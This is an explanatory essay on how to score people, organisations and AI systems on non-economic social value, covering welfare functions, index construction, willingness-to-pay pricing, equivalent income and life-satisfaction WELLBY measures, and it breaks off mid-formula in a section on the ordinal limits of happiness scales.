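# Scoring Agents on Non-Economic Social Value

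## What a social value score is and how one is built

A social value score is a number that stands for how much non-economic good an agent does for a society. The agent may be a person, an organisation, a government or an AI system. A volunteer who visits housebound neighbours and a chatbot that people talk to when they are lonely both change how well other people live, but wages, profits and tax receipts record only part of that change. Scoring the rest is a problem for ethics, measurement theory and welfare economics, which is the study of when one state of a society is better than another.

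### What money totals leave out

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou defined economic welfare as the part of total welfare that can be measured, directly or indirectly, in money. His view of total welfare was much wider, and John Aldrich (2023), in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend*, traces it to Pigou's early essays on ethics. In those essays, the goodness of a state of mind depends on pleasure, good will, love, and a person's ideals, attitude towards beautiful people and things, and enthusiasm for a purpose, only some of which can be measured in money.

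Pigou did not think that this ruined the money measure. In *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), he conceded that economic welfare fails as a "barometer" of total welfare, but replied that economists want to know how welfare would change if a statesman or a private person took a particular action. His reply is relevant to scores for agents, which also concern the effects of actions. It works when the action doesn't affect non-economic welfare. But an employer who raises wages by moving a whole town onto night shifts adds to economic welfare while taking away evenings with family and friends, and only the wages appear in the accounts.

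The boundary of the money measure is also somewhat arbitrary, as Pigou saw. If national income includes only what people sell, a woman's work counts when she does it for wages but not when she does it for her own family, so a man who marries his housekeeper or cook lowers the national income. Sunday school teachers and unpaid organisers would raise it if they agreed to pay one another salaries. According to *Measuring Output*, the share of American women in the labour force rose from about 34 percent in 1950 to about 59 percent in 2004, and child care, cooking and cleaning moved from the home into the market along with them. Part of the growth in measured output was probably work that people had previously done without pay.

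Simon Kuznets, who produced the first official American estimates of national income, gave the best-known warning against treating them as a measure of welfare. The Senate requested the estimates in 1932, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) recounts that Senator Robert La Follette wanted better data for deciding how to spend against the Depression. Kuznets left out the unpaid services of family members because he considered them part of family life rather than the nation's business life. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces his cautions from the 1934 report. He wrote that a definite figure suggests a precision that the thing it measures may lack, and that a country with twice the income of another is twice as well off only given "a host of 'ifs'". In the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), an expert group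 that the Secretary-General appointed in 2025 repeats his statement that the welfare of a nation "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income".

The United Nations group proposes 31 indicators to use alongside gross domestic product (GDP), an economy's total output. They include the share of time that people spend on unpaid domestic and care work, the share who say that most people can be trusted, and the share who felt lonely for "a lot of the day yesterday". Income is a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for these. The group notes that social isolation is associated with poor mental and physical health at every income level. Where public security is weak, people who can afford private protection buy it, and the guards' wages add to GDP. The group applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence and calls it "myopic" to judge the technology's merit by GDP alone.

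### Two meanings of "non-economic"

A good can be called non-economic because nobody trades it or because nobody has put a money value on it. These definitions differ for a house whose owner lives in it. No rent changes hands, but Pigou, following the British income tax authorities, counted the house's services in national income. Similarly, nobody sells unpaid care, but a statistician can price an hour of it at a paid carer's wage. There is no comparable wage for pricing trust between strangers.

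Something can also be traded without having its own price. A home carer sells an hour of washing and cooking, but the client may care more about the conversation, which has no separate charge. A social value score would leave out the whole visit if "non-economic" means untraded, but would include the conversation if it means unpriced. *Measuring what we value*, by the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), an association of scholars, avoids the difficulty by using social interactions and relationships as examples, which are non-economic in both senses. A definition broad enough for both cases is that non-economic good is whatever market prices do not already record, whether or not someone could price it later.

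### Ranking a society and measuring it

Economists have a name for a rule that judges a whole society. A social welfare function takes a description of a state of society and returns a value, higher for a better state. Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed it in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). In its widest form it is

W(z₁, z₂, …, zₘ),

where the z's are everything that bears on the society's welfare: what people consume, how long they work, how healthy they are, whom they can rely on. A narrower version, W = F(u₁, …, uₙ), lets only the well-being of each of the n people count. Neither economist claimed to know the correct W. Someone has to supply the value judgements, and economic analysis works out what follows from them.

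W assigns a value to a whole society, not to a single agent. An obvious way to derive an agent's social value score is to take W for the society with the agent in it and subtract W for the same society without the agent.

How that difference can be used depends on the kind of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race without the times. Any relabelling that keeps the order carries the same information, and the W of Bergson and Samuelson need only be ordinal if the aim is to pick the best available state. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, as with temperature, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. An ordinal W is enough to determine which of two agents would be the greater loss to a given society, because one can rank the society without the first against the society without the second, but it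 cannot support the claim that one agent does twice as much good as the other.

Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues point out in *Social Progress... A Compass* that judging risky plans also requires a cardinal scale. If a plan may leave a society better or worse off than the status quo, nobody can weigh the gamble without some sense of how much better and how much worse. They also allow for pairs of outcomes where neither is better and the two are not equally good, though they acknowledge that this is controversial.

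Averages also need cardinal scales, but people often average ordinal data. Suppose villagers report in a survey whether they trust their neighbours not at all, somewhat or a great deal. In one village, everybody answers "somewhat". In another, half answer "not at all" and half "a great deal". If the answers are coded 1, 2 and 3, both villages average 2. If they are coded 1, 2 and 10, the divided village has the higher average, 5.5 to 2. If they are coded 1, 2.9 and 3, it has the lower average, 2 to 2.9. All three codings preserve the order of the answers, so the survey gives no reason to prefer one.

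### The seven steps

To score agents on social value, a scorer first chooses the factors, which are the parts of social value the scorer thinks matter. This is an ethical decision about what is good for people. The United Nations group chose eight domains of present well-being, from material conditions to environmental quality, and left out "enablers" such as research capacity because it wanted to measure outcomes rather than the means to them. The scorer must also decide what to subtract. In 1937, Kuznets wished for income estimates without items that are "dis-service rather than service", including spending on armaments (quoted from Coyle in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*). A list of outcomes also leaves out how an agent brought them about. Richardson and colleagues give the case of someone who steals from a rich uncle to pay for medicines that save infants. A score based only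 on health outcomes would rate the theft as highly as a gift.

Each factor then needs an indicator, the quantity that someone measures. For health it might be healthy life expectancy, for trust the share of people who say that most people can be trusted, and for companionship the share who did not feel lonely for much of yesterday. The scorer has to judge how much of the factor an indicator can miss and still be acceptable. Loneliness, for example, is an imperfect measure of companionship, because a person can have company all day and feel lonely, or live alone and not mind. The United Nations group preferred indicators that already have regular data for much of the world's population, which is sensible but makes the choice of what to count depend partly on what existing surveys cover. The group also accepts that metrics cannot meaningfully capture violations such as torture and forced disappearances.

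The indicators arrive in different units. Kuznets (1947), in *The Measurement of Economic Growth*, met the same difficulty with a nation's productive resources, which come as numbers of people, tons of minerals, acres of land and horsepower of machinery, with no common base for adding them. Normalisation puts the indicators on one scale, usually from 0 to 1. A common formula is

normalised value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

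where the scorer picks the lowest and highest values. With endpoints of 50 and 80 years, a healthy life expectancy of 65 becomes 0.5; with endpoints of 40 and 80 it becomes 0.625. An extra year adds 1/30 in one case and 1/40 in the other. So the endpoints already affect how much health counts against trust, before anyone has discussed weights.

Now take three invented agents, A, B and C, each with normalised scores on health, trust and companionship.

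| Agent | Health | Trust | Companionship | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.633 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.600 |

The last column needs a fourth and a fifth step. The fourth is to judge the relative importance of the factors and set their weights, the numbers that determine how much each factor counts. Equal weights still require this judgement, because they make one normalised unit of health worth exactly one of trust. The United Nations group calls equal weighting transparent but "essentially arbitrary".

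The fifth step picks an aggregation rule, the formula that turns the weighted indicators into one score. Here it is the weighted average,

score = w₁ × health + w₂ × trust + w₃ × companionship,

with each weight equal to one third. B comes out ahead, at (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3, while A and C tie. The judgement in this step concerns compensation, which means letting a gain on one factor make up for a loss on another. An average allows it without limit. B leads with almost no companionship, and C draws level with A on a third of A's health score. An average also assumes that each factor adds the same amount whatever the level of the others. Pigou doubted this for happiness and virtue: as Aldrich reports, he thought that the more there is of one, the more a given addition to the other improves the whole. Since no agent in the table equals or beats another on all three factors, the data alone do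 not fix an order. Other defensible weights or rules put A first, or C.

The sixth step aggregates over the people in the town. Pigou tried this in 1904 for a proposed tariff on farm produce. Aldrich gives his formula, in slightly different notation, as y = K log(x/m), where y is the satisfaction a person gets from an income of x and m is the income that buys the necessaries of life. Under this formula an extra pound is worth K/x, so it is worth five times as much to a person with a fifth of the income. Pigou estimated that a pound taken from the average man and given to the average landlord gave the landlord one-fifth of the satisfaction that the average man lost. The judgement is in using the same K for both men, which assumes that equal incomes satisfy them equally. Other economists challenged comparisons of this kind in the 1930s. A scorer must also choose between a plain sum and a rule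 that favours the worst off, and several theorems limit which rules can meet even modest conditions.

The order of the fifth and sixth steps matters too. A town of ten where five people are ill and the other five are lonely differs from one where five are both ill and lonely and five are neither. Averaging each indicator over the town before combining the indicators gives both towns the same score, so seeing the difference requires working person by person. The United Nations dashboard includes a multidimensional poverty index to catch such overlaps.

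The seventh step credits a share of the outcome to the agent. B's row doesn't separate what B did from what doctors, families and luck did, so the scorer has to judge what would have happened without B, and then how to divide results that several agents produced together. If a patient survives only because an ambulance driver and a surgeon both did their jobs, comparing the outcome with and without each of them credits each with a whole life saved, for a total of two lives when there was only one patient. Agents who know the formula may also start to work on improving the indicator instead of the good it is meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

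### Four views of the task

People who agree that money totals leave something out disagree about what to do about it. Some economists would price everything in money, asking what people would pay for better health or safer streets, so that social value and market value are measured in the same unit. Others would use people's ratings of their own lives as the common unit and score an agent by how far it raises them. A third group, which includes the makers of many well-known indices, combines several normalised measures into one figure and openly defends the weights. A fourth group rejects a single number and reports the indicators side by side as a dashboard, either because they think some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them, or because they think any set of weights would conceal a disagreement that the public ought to see. The United Nations group drew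 on more than one of these views. It published a dashboard and recommended a few headline numbers to go with it, but could not agree on which.

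## Pricing social value in money

People trade health, time and safety against money all the time. A nurse takes night shifts for extra pay, a commuter pays more rent to live nearer to work, and a parent buys the car with the better crash rating. Economists who want to price social value start from choices like these. If the people of a town would together give up £40,000 a year to keep a service, that sum measures what the service does for them by their own judgement of what matters. No expert has to decide how many units of health equal one unit of trust. An agent's score is then

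V = WTP₁ + WTP₂ + … + WTPₙ,

where WTPᵢ, or willingness to pay, is the most that person i would pay for the change the agent makes. It is negative for anyone whom the change harms.

Blanchet and Fleurbaey (2026), in *Dépasser ou compléter le PIB*, stress that measuring things in money does not imply wanting to put everything up for sale. They also argue that people who build non-monetary indices end up pricing things anyway. The Human Development Index combines income, life expectancy and education, so some amount of extra income always raises it as much as an extra year of life does. That amount is a price for a year of life, but it comes from the index's formula, and there is no reason to expect it to match what people would choose. If any score that includes both income and health has to contain such a price, it seems better to find out which price people use.

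### Asking people and watching what they buy

The direct method is to ask people what they would pay. Suppose a charity visits housebound people in a town of 5,000 households. A survey describes the service, explains that it will close without a local charge, and asks each household for the most it would pay. If the average answer is £8 a year, the stated value is £40,000 a year. This method can value goods that have no market, and it includes the value people place on visits to their neighbours as well as to themselves. But the households don't have to pay the £8 they state, and Mulgan (2010), in *Measuring Social Value*, warns that stated preferences often fail to match what people do.

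Revealed preference avoids this problem by inferring values from real purchases. If 500 houses beside a park each sell for £6,000 more than similar houses elsewhere, their owners have paid £3 million for the park. This assumes the houses are otherwise alike. If the streets by the park also have less crime, part of the £6,000 pays for safety. The total also leaves out the park's value to people who visit from further away.

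Economists can estimate the price of risk from wages. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year for £500 more in pay. Ten thousand such workers receive £5 million between them for a risk that will kill one of them on average, and economists call this £5 million the value of a statistical life. An agent who removes the risk for 20,000 workers prevents two deaths a year on average and scores £10 million. The figure only summarises how workers treat small risks, and none of them has agreed to die for £5 million. It also assumes that they know the risk and could have taken a safer job. If they couldn't, they may have accepted low extra pay because they had no choice, even if the risk worried them.

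Mulgan criticizes revealed preference because few fields have enough usable data. This is a serious problem for non-economic value. Researchers can use house prices to estimate how much people value living near a park, but they can't estimate the value of strangers' trust this way because people don't buy it in a market.

### Dividing priced outcomes by cost

Many charities and their funders compute a social return on investment. They price each outcome, add up the prices and divide by what the work cost. Suppose the visiting charity spends £50,000 a year. It makes 40 people much less lonely, which the analyst prices at £2,000 per person, and prevents ten hospital stays, priced at £3,000 each. The total is £110,000, or £2.20 of social value for every pound spent. A full analysis also subtracts the value of outcomes that would have happened anyway.

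Analysts can take the price of a hospital stay from hospital accounts, but they have to price relief from loneliness using a survey or a money value for life satisfaction. If the analyst prices that relief at £1,000 instead of £2,000, the ratio falls to 1.4, and at £4,000 it rises to 3.8. Mulgan says that analysts often estimate costs and paybacks "quite arbitrarily", and he thinks the results can support rough predictions but not fine decisions. If a funder compares two charities with ratios of 2.2 and 2.6, the difference may come from the analysts' choices rather than the charities' work.

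Analysts usually discount later benefits, which adds to the problem. At 5 percent a year, a £100 benefit that arrives in fifty years counts for less than £9 today. Mulgan objects that social return calculations often borrow commercial discount rates for no good reason, while many countries apply a very low or zero rate in health. A commercial rate would lower the score of an agent whose work mostly helps today's children when they are old.

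For a social value score, the difference between value and cost is a better guide than their ratio, because the ratio ignores scale. A volunteer who spends £100 on bus fares and produces £1,000 of value has a ratio of 10, far above the charity's 2.2. But the volunteer adds only £900 after costs, while the charity adds £60,000.

### Equivalent income

Willingness to pay puts a value on a change, but it doesn't say how well off anyone is. Economists use equivalent income for that. It is the income that, together with reference levels of health and other non-market goods, a person would find exactly as good as their actual situation. Let person i have income yᵢ and non-market circumstances qᵢ, and let q\* be the reference circumstances. Equivalent income yᵢ\* is the number for which

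(yᵢ\*, q\*) ~ᵢ (yᵢ, qᵢ),

where ~ᵢ means that person i is indifferent between the two. If the reference is good health, yᵢ\* equals actual income minus the most that the person would pay to be well. *Does going beyond income make a difference* applies a version of this to the 27 member states of the European Union over 2007–2011 and finds that it changes comparisons between countries substantially.

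Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, gives a general formula. With the logarithm of income and a single other factor, health h on a scale from 0 to 1, it becomes

y\* = y × exp[r(h − h\*)],

where r is the weight of health relative to income in the person's own preferences.

Take Ana, who earns £30,000 and has a chronic lung disease that puts her health at 0.6. Let the reference be full health, h\* = 1, and let r = 1. Her equivalent income is 30,000 × exp(−0.4), or about £20,100, so she would give up about £9,900 a year to be well. Her neighbour Ben earns £24,000 and is healthy, so his equivalent income is also £24,000. Ana has the higher income, but Ben is better off on this measure. A clinic that raises Ana's health to 0.8 lifts her equivalent income to about £24,600, and this gain of roughly £4,450 is the clinic's score for her. A pay rise of £4,450 with no change in her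 health would add only about £3,000 to her equivalent income.

The result depends on the reference level, which someone has to choose on people's behalf because their preferences don't determine it. Suppose Cal is as ill as Ana and earns £24,000, but minds illness much less, with r = 0.2. If the reference is full health, his equivalent income is about £22,200 and he counts as better off than Ana, even though she has the same health and more money. If the reference is their actual health of 0.6, their equivalent incomes equal their actual incomes, so Ana counts as better off. The first ranking respects what each of them thinks of being ill, while the second respects dominance, the principle that someone who is at least as well placed on every factor and better placed on one is better off. Fleurbaey accepts that having to pick reference values is a drawback. He recommends "good" or "normal"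 levels, a reasonable convention under which the measure corrects income for what a person lacks.

Equivalent income is also of little use for assessing the future, since people not yet born have made no trade-offs to observe. In an earlier article, Blanchet and Fleurbaey find relatively strong ethical grounds for equivalent income as a measure of present living standards. They consider an overall measure of sustainability much more problematic, because it needs projections far beyond what statistical offices now produce.

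### A national index in units of income

Benoît Decerf, Marc Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Nora Lustig proposed a national index along these lines in *Beyond GDP: a synthetic index to measure multidimensional progress* (2026). All four worked on the United Nations report on measures beyond GDP. Lustig co-chaired the expert group, Graham was chief editor, and Decerf and Fleurbaey were advisers. The UN report presents the design as one option for a headline figure.

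The calculation starts from household disposable income per person and adjusts it for inequality. The statistician picks an inequality measure, such as the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it. The statistician then raises the figure for countries that are more equal than the global median in a fixed base year and lowers it for those that are less equal. For each non-monetary factor, such as health or environmental quality, the statistician lowers the figure further if the country falls short of a benchmark, which could again be the median.

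Suppose a country has an income of $20,000 per person and a Gini coefficient of 0.46, compared with a reference of 0.40. A simple adjustment for inequality is to multiply income by (1 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.9, which gives $18,000. If people would give up 15 percent of that income to close the gap in life expectancy, the figure falls to $15,300. If they would also give up 5 percent of what remains for air of benchmark quality, it falls to about $14,500.

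The percentages in the last two steps are hard to estimate. According to the United Nations group, existing research provides estimates for life expectancy, but nobody has yet derived weights for some of the other factors from people's preferences. For now, a factor like loneliness could enter only with a guessed weight, which the money approach was supposed to avoid. The index also misses improvements beyond its benchmarks. If a country already meets the health benchmark, a health service that lengthens lives there would add nothing to the index through the health factor, because there is no shortfall to reduce.

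The inequality adjustment can decide the result. Da Costa (2025), in *Beyond GDP and Life Expectancy*, developed an equivalent income measure that accounts for inequality in income and length of life. Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues use this kind of measure to compare the European Union with the United States. American households had higher incomes throughout 2000–2022, but Europeans' longer and more equal lives close much of the gap. When income inequality is also included, Europe moves ahead around 2010, even if society is only moderately averse to inequality. Benczur and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing across the Atlantic*, report that Europe had passed the United States by 2022. The revised version of Da Costa's paper, *Beyond GDP and life expectancy* (2026), cautions that levels and trends are highly sensitive to value judgements, above all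 to the degree of inequality aversion. A person's choices between income and health can show what a longer life is worth to that person, but not how much a society should mind that some people die young.

### Rich people's willingness to pay

People with more money can pay more for the same good. Mulgan ties social value to "effective demand", meaning that someone is willing to pay for the outcome. He notes that homeless people, migrant workers and people with mental illnesses have clear needs but lack the resources to turn them into demand, and he wants foundations to persuade governments and larger charities to pay for services to these groups. A scorer who adds up willingness to pay would still record little value in serving them.

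The usual reply is to apply distributional weights, which multiply each person's willingness to pay by a number that falls as income rises. Suppose a council can open one library in either of two districts with 1,000 residents each. In the richer district people earn £60,000 and would pay £60 each. In the poorer one they earn £20,000 and would pay £30 each, which is a larger share of their income. A common formula is

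weight = (reference income / person's income)^η,

where a higher η (eta) gives more weight to poorer people. With a reference income of £30,000, the library is worth the following amounts.

| η | Weight, richer district | Weight, poorer district | Value, richer district | Value, poorer district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | £60,000 | £30,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.22 | £42,400 | £36,700 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | £30,000 | £45,000 |
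| 1.3 | 0.41 | 1.69 | £24,400 | £50,800 |

The comparison favors the poorer district once η exceeds about 0.63. Setting η = 1 assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, as the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, has used 1.3. Economists estimate η partly from how people save and insure themselves, but using it to compare people still requires Pigou's assumption that equal incomes give them equal satisfaction.

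Some economists object to the weights because the council could build in the richer district and have its residents pay £45,000 to the poorer one. The richer residents would still be £15,000 ahead, and the poorer residents would have more than the library was worth to them. Everyone would prefer this to a library in the poorer district. The objection is sound if the payment is made. If the council builds in the richer district without the payment, the poorer residents get nothing, and a score for what the council actually did should reflect that.

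Fleurbaey thinks official weights do too little. He points out that the Green Book and the Biden administration's Circular A-4 (US guidance that the Trump administration revoked in 2025) adjust only for an extra pound mattering less to a richer person. They give no further priority to people whose lives go badly. They also base the weights on income alone. In the library example, Ana's £30,000 income gives her a weight of exactly 1, although her illness leaves her with an equivalent income of £20,100.

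### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence against stated values comes from a survey in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges et al., 1993), which asked people how much their households would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group read that nets over the ponds would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

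These answers imply a value of 4 cents per bird in the first group and about a twentieth of a cent in the last. An agent who saved 200,000 birds would score only 10 percent more than one who saved 2,000. A common explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel, regardless of how many birds the question mentions.

Defenders of such surveys have criticised the questionnaire, which also described the birds as shares of the whole population: much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent. Respondents may reasonably have treated all three as a small loss to the species. The researchers recruited people in shopping malls. Exxon, which faced claims over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, funded the work. Richard Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) reviewed the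 wider literature and found that in most tests people did offer to pay more for a larger amount of a good.

Carson's review makes it unlikely that people always ignore quantity, but it doesn't fully justify the scores. A survey passes the usual test if the average value for the larger amount is higher by more than chance would explain. In a large sample, a 20 percent increase for a hundred times as many birds could pass. Values needn't rise in proportion, since people may care less about each additional bird. But a scorer who compares a small agent with a large one needs to know how much the value rises, and the evidence is weakest on that point.

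### Goods that people refuse to price

Some people won't name a figure. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term "protected values" in 1997 for values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who calls them sacred values, studied how people react when someone else makes the trade. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who could save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant or save the hospital $1 million. Participants thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even if he chose the boy. They thought better of him for deliberating for a long time when the choice was between two sick children.

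Survey answers are hard to average when some people refuse to name a price. Suppose a survey asks 100 people what payment they would accept for the loss of an old burial ground. Seventy say £20 and thirty say that no sum would be enough. If the analyst drops the refusals, the average is £20. Entering them as zeros reduces it to £14, so the people who care most lower the measured value of the place. If the analyst accepts that no sum would be enough for those thirty people, the average can't be calculated.

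Defenders of pricing can reply that the $1 million would have treated other patients, so the administrator was weighing lives against lives. People who would never sell a life also accept a small risk of killing someone when they drive to the shops. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people often relax their protected values when they consider counterexamples or when the harm is small or improbable. This is a good defence of prices for small risks to health and safety, but it is less convincing for the burial ground, where the loss is certain and people object to the exchange itself.

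Mulgan cites a British study in which replacing prison with drug treatment, surveillance and behavioural programmes saved taxpayers up to $130,000 per offender, or up to $300,000 including savings to victims. Many people still want prison because they think offenders deserve it, and a larger saving wouldn't address that objection.

### Accounting, management and assessment

Mulgan's broader criticism is that people expect to use one metric to account to outsiders, run an organisation and assess its effect on society. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, uses legally required accounts for investors, separate internal figures to allocate resources, and other measures for its contribution to the economy. Charities and public bodies often want a single social value figure for all three purposes, but Mulgan thinks the findings of an organisation that uses one this way are "almost certainly flawed".

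The visiting charity's funders, for example, need figures that an auditor can check, such as the number of visits and their cost. Its manager has to decide whether to send the next volunteer to Mrs Jones or to a new client, and an average of £2,000 per person doesn't help with that decision. Someone assessing the charity's effect on the town has to include relatives who can keep their jobs and hospital beds that stay free, most of which the charity doesn't record.

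Mulgan's organisation, the Young Foundation, built a tool for Britain's National Health Service that was meant only for internal decisions. Users rate a proposed innovation from 0 to 5 on items in four categories: strategic fit, likely health outcomes, savings and other economic effects, and the risks of carrying it out. They also record how reliable the evidence is, and they don't combine the ratings into one number. When Mulgan wrote, ten regional funds worth about $350 million in total were using it.

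His criticism applies most directly to the social return ratio, which charities may quote to donors and use to choose between projects. It applies much less to equivalent income, whose advocates use it to assess how well people live and do not propose it for planning a charity's visits.

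## Using people's ratings of their own lives

To include loneliness in a money measure, a scorer has to know how much income people would give up for company, and nobody has a good estimate. The economists Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, who argue for ratings in *Wellbeing: Science and Policy* (2023), would start from a question that people can answer more easily. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

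A woman who answers 7 has taken account of her bad knee, her good marriage and her dull job, and has given each the importance it has for her. Her answer already contains the weighting that the maker of an index would have to defend. Analysts can estimate the average weights afterwards by fitting an equation to thousands of such answers:

life satisfaction = a + b₁ × health + b₂ × trust + b₃ × companionship + …

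Each b is the number of points that goes with one more unit of that factor when the others stay the same. In *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), Andrew Clark, Layard and colleagues used such equations and found that mental health explained more of the differences in life satisfaction than income did. If they are right, an agent who treats depression does far more good than the effect on patients' earnings would suggest.

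Ratings also avoid two problems with willingness to pay. A point counts the same whether a rich or a poor person reports it, so analysts don't have to correct for what people can afford. People also rate the life they are living, whereas a stated value usually rests on a prediction. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) notes that people predict their own satisfaction badly, and that a general question about life doesn't draw their attention to what the analyst wants to value.

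The wording matters, though, because surveys also ask how happy people felt yesterday, which measures momentary feeling, and how worthwhile they find the things they do, which measures a sense of purpose. A hospice volunteer may have felt miserable yesterday but find the work deeply worthwhile and give her life as a whole a 7. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* favours life satisfaction because it combines people's emotions with their judgement of how their life compares with their hopes. But a trip to the cinema will hardly affect life satisfaction, so an agent who mostly provides pleasant evenings would score higher on a measure of momentary feeling.

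### The WELLBY and its money value

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. If a befriending scheme raises the satisfaction of 100 people by 0.4 points for two years, it produces

100 × 0.4 × 2 = 80 WELLBYs.

Ten people who each gain 4 points for two years also produce a total of 80. The total is the same whether they start at 2 or at 6, and HM Treasury acknowledges that its method gives no extra weight to people whose satisfaction is low.

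British officials may convert WELLBYs into money at £13,000 each in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At that rate, the scheme's 80 WELLBYs are worth £1.04 million before discounting, with a range of £800,000 to £1.28 million. In the last section, the visiting charity's analyst valued relief from loneliness at £2,000 per person. At £13,000 per WELLBY, that figure is right if the visits raise satisfaction by about 0.15 points for a year, which a trial could test.

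HM Treasury derived the lower figure from the value it already used for a quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health), which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8. The rating at which people would be indifferent between living and dying is much harder to estimate. One small survey found it was about 2, but far more people rate their lives at 2 or below than die by suicide, so the Treasury assumed 1. A healthy year is then worth seven points, and one point is worth £70,158 / 7, or £10,023. Had the Treasury assumed 2, one point would be worth about £11,700.

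The higher figure comes from an experiment by the economist Daniel Fujiwara, in which 282 people made ten choices each. He estimated how much satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, rises with the logarithm of income. The Treasury converted his coefficient to the 0 to 10 scale by multiplying it by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of possible answers, which gave 1.96. An extra pound then adds 1.96 / income points, so one point is worth income / 1.96, or about £15,600 at average earnings of £30,673. The Treasury rounded this up to £16,000 before taking the midpoint. Multiplying by 10/6 instead, the ratio of the lengths of the two scales, would give about £14,700.

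A much larger disagreement concerns the effect of income on life satisfaction. Research on lottery winners over many years suggests a coefficient as low as 0.35. At that value, each point of satisfaction is worth about £80,000, more than the Treasury's value for a whole year of healthy life. The Treasury rejected this mainly because it wanted values consistent with the ones it already used. It also argued that the long-run effect of a windfall differs from what people would pay for a small change. These are sensible reasons for a finance ministry, but they make the £13,000 figure partly an administrative choice. The figure doesn't affect comparisons between two agents scored in WELLBYs, and matters only when WELLBYs have to be compared with costs or wages.

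The figure is still current. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* defines the WELLBY and refers readers to the separate wellbeing guidance for its value. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update that guidance, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 text without announcing a revision.

Ratings can also measure harm. The water company Anglian Water commissioned a study that matched survey answers on life satisfaction with flood records. At HM Treasury's rate, sewage inside a home costs £145,220 per property, while a survey of what customers would pay to avoid such floods gave £101,500. For sewage outside the home, the figures are £16,375 and £7,200. The Treasury suggests the gap may arise because the ratings come from people whose homes flooded and the stated values from people imagining a risk. The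 study's analysts acknowledged that other differences between flooded and dry households could explain part of the effect.

This problem is worse for small organisations, which rarely have a trial to rely on. Ricket and Goodspeed (2025), in *Impact measurement for social enterprises*, propose WELLBY values for American social enterprises, based on a price of $100,000 to $150,000 for a quality-adjusted life year. Dividing by the Treasury's seven points would make a WELLBY worth roughly $14,300 to $21,400. They estimate how many points an outcome is worth by comparing people with and without it in a national survey from 2011 to 2014, allowing for income, health and other known influences. But people who feel they belong somewhere may have been more cheerful to begin with, in which case an enterprise that claimed credit for the whole difference would score too high.

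### People who have learned to expect little

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that people who have been poor or mistreated for a long time adjust their hopes to what seems possible, and then report that they are fine. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers called their health bad or indifferent, but only about 2.5 percent of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had come to regard their poor health as normal. The survey asked about health, but a question about life as a whole gives people even more room to adjust their standards.

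Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi, in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), found evidence against the idea that people soon get used to anything. In yearly interviews with almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012, life satisfaction fell when people became poor and stayed low for as long as the poverty lasted. This doesn't answer Sen, because most of these people had known something better and lived among neighbours who still had it, whereas his widows may never have expected a doctor.

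The difficulty is serious for an agent whose work raises expectations. Suppose a women's group teaches 50 wives that they have a right to their own wages, and in the first year their average rating drops from 7 to 6 as they see how they have been treated. The group scores minus 50 WELLBYs for that year. Later gains may outweigh the loss, but a funder who evaluates the group after twelve months would close it. Sen's answer was to look at capabilities, the real opportunities people have, however satisfied they say they are.

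### Relabelling the scale

Even if everyone answers honestly and with the same standards, averaging their ratings may not be valid. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) generalises the problem of the two villages whose ranking on average trust reversed when the answers were coded with different numbers. If a survey asks people whether they are "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy, then without further assumptions we can be certain that group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A at the top is at least as large as the share of B in the middle. Real groups almost never meet these conditions.

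Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang reply that the ranking is then safe only if both curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose the town of North has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while South has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Now relabel every level of happiness h as exp(ch), with c above zero. Everyone keeps their place in the order, but the steps at the top become larger. A group's average becomes

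exp(cμ + c²σ²/2),

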